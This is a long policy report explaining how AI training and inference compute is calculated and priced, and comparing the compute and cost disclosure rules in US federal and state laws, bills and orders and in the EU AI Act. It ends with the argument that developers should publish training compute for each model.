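# Mandatory compute and cost disclosure as a tool for AI oversight

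## What compute and cost figures measure

Under compute disclosure, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) report how much computation they use and what they use it for. Under cost disclosure, they report what they pay for it. Some governments already require limited disclosure, mostly through a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Various proposals would go further by requiring companies to publish a total for every model, show how they divide their computing among research, safety work and customers, or keep their accounts in a format set by a regulator, as electric utilities do. All of them use three units and some short calculations.

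The word "compute" has two common senses, the chips that do the work and the amount of work they do. The amount of work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second is then the car's speed. Companies mostly log and pay for chip-hours, and a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Cost figures use a third unit, dollars.

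### The two approximations

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. It processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might have 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rest require no arithmetic.

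*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts the operations in a transformer, the design behind most language models. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. This computation is called a forward pass, and running a finished model, or inference, involves only forward passes.

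Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the chip calculates one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the signals between layers. Forward and backward together come to 6N FLOP per token, and over D tokens of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference takes about 2 × (2 × 10^11), or 4 × 10^11 FLOP, for each token.

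Both formulas omit some terms, of which attention is the most likely to matter. Attention is the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, and the compute it requires grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the attention term as a share of 2N equals the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). If the example model uses all its parameters on every token and has a width of 12,000, attention adds between 5 and 6 percent for texts of 8,000 tokens. At 144,000 tokens, it takes as much compute as everything else together, though some newer designs reduce this. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) treats 2N as the limit approached with large models, or with short texts and small vocabularies.

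A smaller discrepancy comes from how studies count N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while the other standard study, known as Chinchilla, counted every parameter. The choice changes the total by about one percent for a model of 200 billion parameters, but it can distort the result for very small models.

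### One model from first experiment to last customer

The main training run is only one part of the compute used on a model. The table below adds figures for the rest. The main run's figure comes from the calculation above. The other rows, including the number of tokens served, are assumptions chosen only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Stage | Work done | Formula | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 100 trial models, each with 5 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens | 6ND, a hundred times | 1.5 × 10^24 |
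| Abandoned run | A full-size run that engineers stop halfway | Half of 6ND | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | An older model of equal size writes 5 trillion tokens of training text | 2N per token | 2 × 10^24 |
| Main training run | 20 trillion tokens | 6ND | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Post-training | The model writes 3 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on them | 2N + 6N per token | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Inference | The model serves 100 trillion tokens | 2N per token | 4 × 10^25 |

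Developers first run experiments, training small models to choose settings and data for a large run. They sometimes abandon large runs too. The main run, called pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model, partly by fine-tuning it on selected examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, so a good part of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference. A company that divides its computing into "training" and "inference" must decide which category to count this part in.

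Sources disagree about how much of this counts as a model's "training compute". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard and noted that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Counted that way, the example model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all the compute the developer used on the project, including compute for discarded versions and for any "teacher" model whose outputs the new one learned from. They would exclude free resources released by others and work that serves only to reduce risks to society. If nothing in the table qualifies for those exemptions, their rule gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes post-training as far lighter than pre-training. That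 was true of earlier models, but developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so a figure that covers only pre-training now omits more than it used to.

Most inference happens after the model is finished. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the developer's own staff and systems, such as when the model writes the company's code. Both take 2N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for training, so inference compute matches that of the main run once the model has handled three times as many tokens as it trained on, which here means 60 trillion. At a trillion tokens a day, that takes two months. At 100 trillion tokens, inference totals 4 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds more than the main run. According to the law-journal article, inference compute for a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A figure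 for training compute therefore gives little idea of how much computing a company does.

### From FLOP to chip-hours to dollars

Converting FLOP into chip-hours requires an estimate of how fast each chip runs. Nvidia rates its H100, a 2022 chip whose rental price several indexes track, at just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. A reasonable estimate for a well-managed run is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the rating. At that speed, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP takes 6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 17 million chip-hours, which is about 70 days on ten thousand chips.

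At $2 an hour, those hours cost about $33 million. Two dollars was a fair contract price early in 2026 but is now too low. By mid-October, an index of actual transactions at specialised AI cloud companies stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which brings the total to about $46 million. The median advertised rate that week was $3.53, or $59 million for the run. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, as 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported. At the new price, the whole run would cost $75 million.

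The date of the contract affects the cost as much as the seller does. In the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of H100 contract prices ran from $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025 and from $2.10 to $2.70 the following April. A developer would have paid $24 million for the run at the bottom of the October range and $45 million at the top of the April range, for the same number of FLOP.

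Chip-hours can also change substantially while FLOP stay the same and cost changes little. Nvidia's newer B200 does the same arithmetic a little more than twice as fast as the H100. If it reaches 9 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the example run takes 7.4 million chip-hours instead of 17 million. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports rental prices from the compute-trading platform Ornn for early September 2026: $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200. At those prices, the run costs about $55 million on H100s and $50 million on B200s. Anyone comparing two companies by chip-hours would need to know which chips each used.

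During inference, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and it often spends more time fetching than calculating. Serving the 100 trillion tokens takes only two-thirds more FLOP than the main training run. But if serving reaches only half the useful speed of training, it takes about 56 million chip-hours, more than three times as many as the main run. A company's reported split between training and serving therefore depends on the unit it uses.

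Many large developers own their chips, so their cost per hour depends on how many years of use they assume. A chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the surrounding equipment, comes to $1.14 an hour over four years or 76 cents over six, before electricity. This assumption is contentious. According to 정, the investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by writing off AI chips too slowly.

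Some spending involves no FLOP. Casper and colleagues point out that human-written text is expensive but requires no computation, while machine-generated text is cheap but requires a great deal. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, it knows exactly what it paid but can only estimate the compute used to produce them.

Sales figures are an even worse guide to the volume of computing. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers' use of AI surged, but their spending on it slowed sharply. An outsider inferring the volume of computing from revenue that year could easily have got the direction wrong.

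### Who sees the figure

A company can disclose the same number to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to an auditor who may inspect the records behind it. Similarly, businesses publish annual reports, file tax returns and open their ledgers to auditors.

A public report lets researchers, journalists and rivals compare companies, so companies will want it short. In the example above, it might contain one line, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a note on which stages that covers. A confidential report can include the whole table because competitors don't see it, but outsiders then have to trust the agency to read and act on it. Neither kind of report proves that its figures are accurate.

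An auditor can check a developer's reported FLOP count by calculating it in two ways. One uses the model's size and the number of training tokens, which are recorded in design documents and training records. The other multiplies chip-hours by the chips' useful speed, using the computing cluster's logs and bills. If the company claims 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP but the logs record 30 million H100-hours, more than that total would normally need, the auditor can ask why. Poor efficiency or a restarted run may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. They expect this to help regulators spot problems and to make companies more careful. The auditor could state whether the reported total is sound without publishing the details.

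### Triggers and information

One way governments can use a compute figure is as a trigger that decides whether a duty applies, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favours this use and describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A trigger has to work early. Developers can calculate the 6ND estimate of training compute before a run begins because they choose the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in advance.

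The precision of a compute count matters only when a model is near the threshold. The example model is above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below one of 10^26, whether the count is 2.4 or 4.4 × 10^25. If the threshold were 3 × 10^25, the counting rule would determine whether the model crossed it, and the developer would have a strong reason to prefer the narrow rule. Casper and colleagues would set a separate threshold for cost, so that a developer could not avoid oversight by keeping compute low and, say, paying people to write data that a machine would otherwise generate.

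When a compute figure is used as information, its size matters wherever the thresholds lie. A regulator might want to know whether a company's training runs are growing tenfold a year, or whether the company now uses more compute for internal inference than for serving customers. A court could treat training compute as evidence of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm, a possibility the law-journal article raises even where no threshold exists. The gap between 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 matters for these purposes. If one company counts every stage of development and another counts only the main run, the first will appear to have used nearly twice the compute for the same model.

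## What existing laws require developers to report

Laws on advanced AI mostly use compute to determine which developers have extra duties. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold measured in FLOP has to publish safety plans, report accidents or submit to audits, but it rarely has to disclose how much compute it used. The main exceptions are the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order that lasted less than 15 months.

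### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

The order applied to any developer that trained, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can do some AI arithmetic in whole numbers, so this wording stopped developers from avoiding the order by switching number formats. Later American laws repeat the wording, and "FLOP" below covers both kinds of operation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind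 might help someone design a pathogen.

These developers had to keep the department informed about their current and planned training, the ownership and protection of their models' weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not list a model's total FLOP among these subjects, so reporting revealed that a company was working above the threshold, but not how far above it.

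The rule for clusters did require owners to report a quantity, the cluster's total computing power, along with its location. It applied to any cluster in a single data centre that could reach 10^20 operations per second and whose machines exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated 16-bit performance. Running at 40 percent of its rating, such a cluster would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 29 days. The report would have covered the cluster's capacity, regardless of how its owner used it.

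In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports quarterly. An American company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The proposal raised the networking speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second. After a company notified it, the bureau would send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau would write the questions itself, so it could ask for FLOP totals or chip-hours. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet the tests. Under the Defense Production Act, wilful failure to comply can bring a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which would be negligible for a company able to pay for such a run.

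President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, another order told agencies to review their actions under it, and the bureau never finalized its proposal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order still proved that compute reporting was administratively workable, even though nobody tested the reports against a company that wanted to mislead. This gives the order too much credit, because the department collected information from some developers in early 2024 but the quarterly reports never began.

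### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, collects compute figures from providers of "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the Union, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will.

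The notification must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means a compute estimate. The provider may still argue that its model is harmless. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but it does not have to publish their compute.

The developer of the example model from the previous section would have to notify the Commission but would have owed nothing under Biden's order.

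A second set of duties extends well below 10^25. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk. Commission guidelines, which also explain what computation to count, take 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents of the documentation, and two of its entries matter here:

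- the computational resources used in training, such as the number of FLOP, together with the training time;
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption, which the provider may work out from its compute if it has no measurement.

The provider keeps this file and hands it over if the AI Office (the Commission's unit for these models) or a national authority asks for it. There is no annual filing, and the file is not public.

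The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, turns Annex XI into a form. The company gives the AI Office its training compute in FLOP to at least two significant figures, its training time in both calendar days and chip-days for each type of chip, and its training energy in megawatt-hours. It also describes how it measured them. An official can use the FLOP and chip-day figures to make the cross-check described earlier. At the speed assumed there, a developer that reports 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s should also report about 700,000 chip-days.

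The form also covers inference. The company chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports the compute it requires. For the example model, 2N FLOP per token gives 4 × 10^16 FLOP. This figure indicates how demanding the model is to run, but an official cannot calculate total inference compute from it without the number of tokens served, which the form does not require. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the thresholds it surveyed, including the EU's, attach no obligation to inference. That is correct for the thresholds, though the form does require this per-task figure.

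OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form, and Meta refused to sign. Annex XI still applies to xAI and Meta, but they can choose how to present their figures, so the AI Office may find their documents harder to compare.

Cost plays only a minor role in the Act. The Commission can class a model as posing systemic risk even below 10^25 FLOP, using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is compute, which the Commission may judge indirectly from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training. Providers have no standing duty to report what they spent.

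These duties took effect in August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. But the Commission still relies on companies' own figures. In his paper on hardware, Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has built an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

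### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. For a modified version of a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because he considered a model's size a poor guide to its danger.

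The bill would have required developers of covered models to have a written safety protocol and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. They would also have had to send the state's attorney general regular statements of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for violations that caused serious harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones.

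Under the dollar test, whether a training run qualified would have depended on GPU rental prices. At the speed assumed in the previous section, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. It costs $101 million at $1.45 an hour, the bottom of SemiAnalysis' range for October 2025, and only just qualifies. At the $2.74 that EconoTimes reported a year later, it costs $190 million. If rents had fallen slightly below that October low, a developer could have trained the same model without being covered by the law.

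Newsom signed California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. It uses revenue instead of training cost, placing the heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, both to meet opponents' concerns. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and European rules, finds more broadly that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resemble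 existing industry practice passed.

SB 53 requires several documents:

- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions.
- Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and they also publish a general framework for managing such risk.
- Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
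- All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails in these duties for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can meet all of them without disclosing the FLOP used in training, the compute used for inference, or the cost of either. The summaries of risk from internal use come closest, since a developer could hardly assess that risk without knowing how widely its staff and systems use the model, but the law does not require it to report the amount of use.

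*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The law produces very little evidence about compute. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, need updating. To give sensible advice, the department needs to know how many models fall just above or below that threshold, and it will have to rely on public estimates or ask companies.

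The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, the state has already opened registration for large developers, which will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and, under the amended Act, $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the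 Act. New York requires faster reports than California and keeps a register of developers, but it has no standard form for reporting compute.

Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and restore a requirement that California had removed. They could bring outside auditors to the places where compute logs are kept, though the Act is a safety law modeled on California's, not an accounting law.

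### The federal proposals of 2026

All three state laws may be short-lived. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could reach all three laws.

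In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, again including later training, and sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The $50 million figure is low enough to cover heavily funded companies with little revenue, which a $500 million threshold would miss.

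The bill defines that spending as money paid or incurred for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company accounts for it. This includes safety testing but apparently not the cost of serving customers. Some costs are hard to classify. When a company's own model writes code for the next one, the inference is arguably a development cost, but the same chips may have been serving customers an hour earlier. Companies near a threshold would have to settle such questions every month, because the bill tests their status on the first day of each month.

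Developers would not have to tell the government the result. Before building or operating a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, giving its names, addresses, main owners and contact details. The resulting public register would show that a company had spent at least $1 billion in three years, but not how much it had spent. Every frontier developer would also publish a transparency report when it released a model. This report resembles California's and likewise has no entry for compute or cost.

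Outside examiners would see more. Each large developer would pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are adequate and report at least every six months. Both could inspect any records reasonably necessary for their work, and these might well include cluster logs. The bill does not require their reports to cover compute, but the Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments, and a future Under Secretary might add compute to them.

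The Under Secretary would also review the thresholds at least every two years, considering more efficient algorithms and chips and changes in the cost of training. As in California, the bill provides no regular figures for that review. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The bill's other duties are similar to those in the state laws. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life were in imminent danger, and large developers would normally summarise the risks of internal use every three months. Breaches of the transparency rules could cost $1 million per violation per day, and failure to register $10,000 a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10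 million a day for defying the suspension. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill would override. None of those three laws collects compute totals, and the bill would not either.

Congress has not passed the bill, so the state laws stand as of December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved by committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

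In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would set a lower compute threshold and require independent safety testing. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if their developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The example model would be covered if its developer met either financial condition.

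In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. That restriction would also affect disclosure, because it would remove the means by which an official under the FRONTIER Act might standardise what evaluators record about compute. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the clause on state laws, and the text is still a company draft that is not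 before Congress.

### The measures side by side

The table covers the laws, orders and bills that governments or legislators have put forward, with their status in December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What decides coverage | Compute figures collected | Inference and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Capacity of each large cluster | Neither |
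| Commerce Department proposal | Never made final | 10^26 FLOP; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Left to the bureau's questions | Left to the bureau's questions |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Training FLOP, time and energy | Inference compute for one sample task, under the voluntary code; no cost |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute | None | Cost decides coverage and some fines |
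| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Neither |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, on California's model | As in California | As in California |
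| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | 10^26 FLOP; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | None | Spending decides the tier, but companies do not file it |

Every law in the table uses compute to help decide which developers it covers, but the American laws rarely use compute alone. In California, a developer that exceeds 10^26 FLOP but has little revenue has only light duties. Revenue determines who must write a safety framework, and an agency can usually check a company's revenue more easily than its FLOP.

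Only the EU requires developers to report a model's training compute, and they submit the detailed documentation only on request. The American order would have told officials where large clusters are, which no current law does. Under the state laws, a developer whose largest model used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can file the same documents, with the same answers, as one whose largest model used a hundred times as much.

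Existing laws require almost no reporting on inference, apart from the sample task on the European form. Lawmakers have several times used cost to decide which companies a bill covers, in SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and now the FRONTIER Act, without requiring companies to file the amounts. If the FRONTIER Act passed, companies near its spending thresholds would have to calculate their AI costs every month under a definition that no accounting standard yet explains.

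## The case for publishing the compute used to train each model

The simplest proposal is that AI companies should publish the training compute of every model. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) made this case in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, published in December on Our World in Data, a research and data site linked to the University of Oxford. They begin with the companies' own promises. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to "be extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

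A company can fairly say that it needs time to set up public reports on security incidents or to explain how it tests models for risk. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that a company doesn't need that time to disclose training compute, because it already needs the figure for regulators and could publish it the same day. Companies do already need the figure in Europe, at least, where the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep it on file.

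### Compute and methods face different limits

The article argues for publishing training compute because AI progress has two sources. Companies train models with more compute, and researchers find better ways to design and train them, which the article calls "know-how".

More compute requires chips, which come from very few factories, and electricity, which local grids can't always supply. New factories and power plants take years to build, governments can restrict chip exports, and towns can oppose data centres. If most recent progress came from compute, these limits could eventually slow it. Better methods need no new factories, so if they drove most of the progress, models could keep improving quickly and governments would have little time to react. Similarly, people living through the Industrial Revolution could not tell how far growth would go without knowing whether it came from longer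 working hours, which have an obvious limit, or from better machines.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, explains how researchers usually separate the two. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. If a new method reaches the same capability with a fifth of the compute, its efficiency gain is 5. Then:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

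Suppose a company's effective compute grew tenfold in a year while its physical compute grew fourfold. Better methods supplied the remaining factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, physical compute accounts for 60 percent of the growth and methods for 40 percent.

Fourfold annual growth in training compute is realistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a similar rate for Anthropic and a threefold rate for OpenAI, but those figures measure spending on all compute, not the FLOP used to train any one model.

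### How outsiders estimate training compute

Our World in Data's chart of training compute uses Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch's *AI scaling* page. Companies reported a few of the charted figures, and Epoch's researchers estimated the rest.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database, describes three methods. Where a developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch counts the operations, which for language models means using the 6ND formula. Otherwise it may work from the hardware. OpenAI wrote that it trained the larger version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip or the equivalent. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Epoch assumed that the run achieved 30 percent of that:

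2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When a company has published neither set of details, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its scores on standard tests, using the compute other models needed to reach those scores. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but for DeepSeek-V2 the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

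Estimates of training compute based on test scores can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, because they assume that the new model is about as efficient as the models it is compared with. If its developer has found a better method, the calculation counts the improvement as extra compute. Epoch therefore tells researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to test scores. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because the model came out later than the comparison models and probably used its compute more efficiently.

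Epoch gives each database entry a confidence label with 90 percent bounds. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch's example of a speculative entry is GPT-4, because the estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

Many of the most important models have no compute estimate. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. It could not give a figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it named 22 more models that might also belong on the list. Coverage has since worsened. Ritchie writes that half the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart, and that most of the missing ones are frontier models. On a separate timeline of the leading models, none has a figure from its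 developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate.

In a statement from Anthropic on 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimated the compute behind the company's models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

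LessWrong users discussed the news in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but now guessed about 25,000 H100s' worth. Nesov still could not tell which models the word "most" covered, or whether Anthropic had trained them in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. backslashN took the statement as bad news for proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large clusters, because a dangerous model might need less compute than the agreements' designers had assumed. If one vague sentence from a company can change outsiders' estimates this much, a figure for each model would be useful.

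### What an error of 30 does

To recalculate the 2.5-fold gain, outsiders need to know the compute used to train last year's model and this year's. The table shows how the calculated gain varies as those two figures become less certain. It assumes that effective compute actually grew tenfold, that each error is lognormal (equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor) and that the two errors are independent. The ranges are 90 percent ranges.

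| What outsiders know about compute | Growth in physical compute | Contribution of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures exactly | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both within 30 percent | 2.8 to 5.8 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Last year's exactly, this year's within a factor of 30 | 0.13 to 120 | 0.08 to 75 |
| Both within a factor of 30 | 0.03 to 490 | 0.02 to 310 |

If just one of the two figures could be off by a factor of 30, methods might have become anywhere from 12 times worse to 75 times better. If both figures were accurate to within 30 percent, outsiders could be fairly sure that methods improved and that compute grew by more than methods improved, though the two ranges would overlap a little.

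Published estimates of progress in methods are nearly as imprecise. Ho collected estimates whose error ranges ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and mainly blamed a shortage of good data, which exists partly because researchers often don't know how much compute a model used. Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a gain of 5 times a year using one family of models as its reference and 4 times using another. The range for the second estimate was 1 to 10, where 1 means no progress.

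With so little data, a few models can decide the result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combined Epoch's compute estimates with test scores and put catch-up algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year. A LessWrong commenter replied that the high figure came mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If developers published compute totals for dozens of recent models, any two would affect the estimate less.

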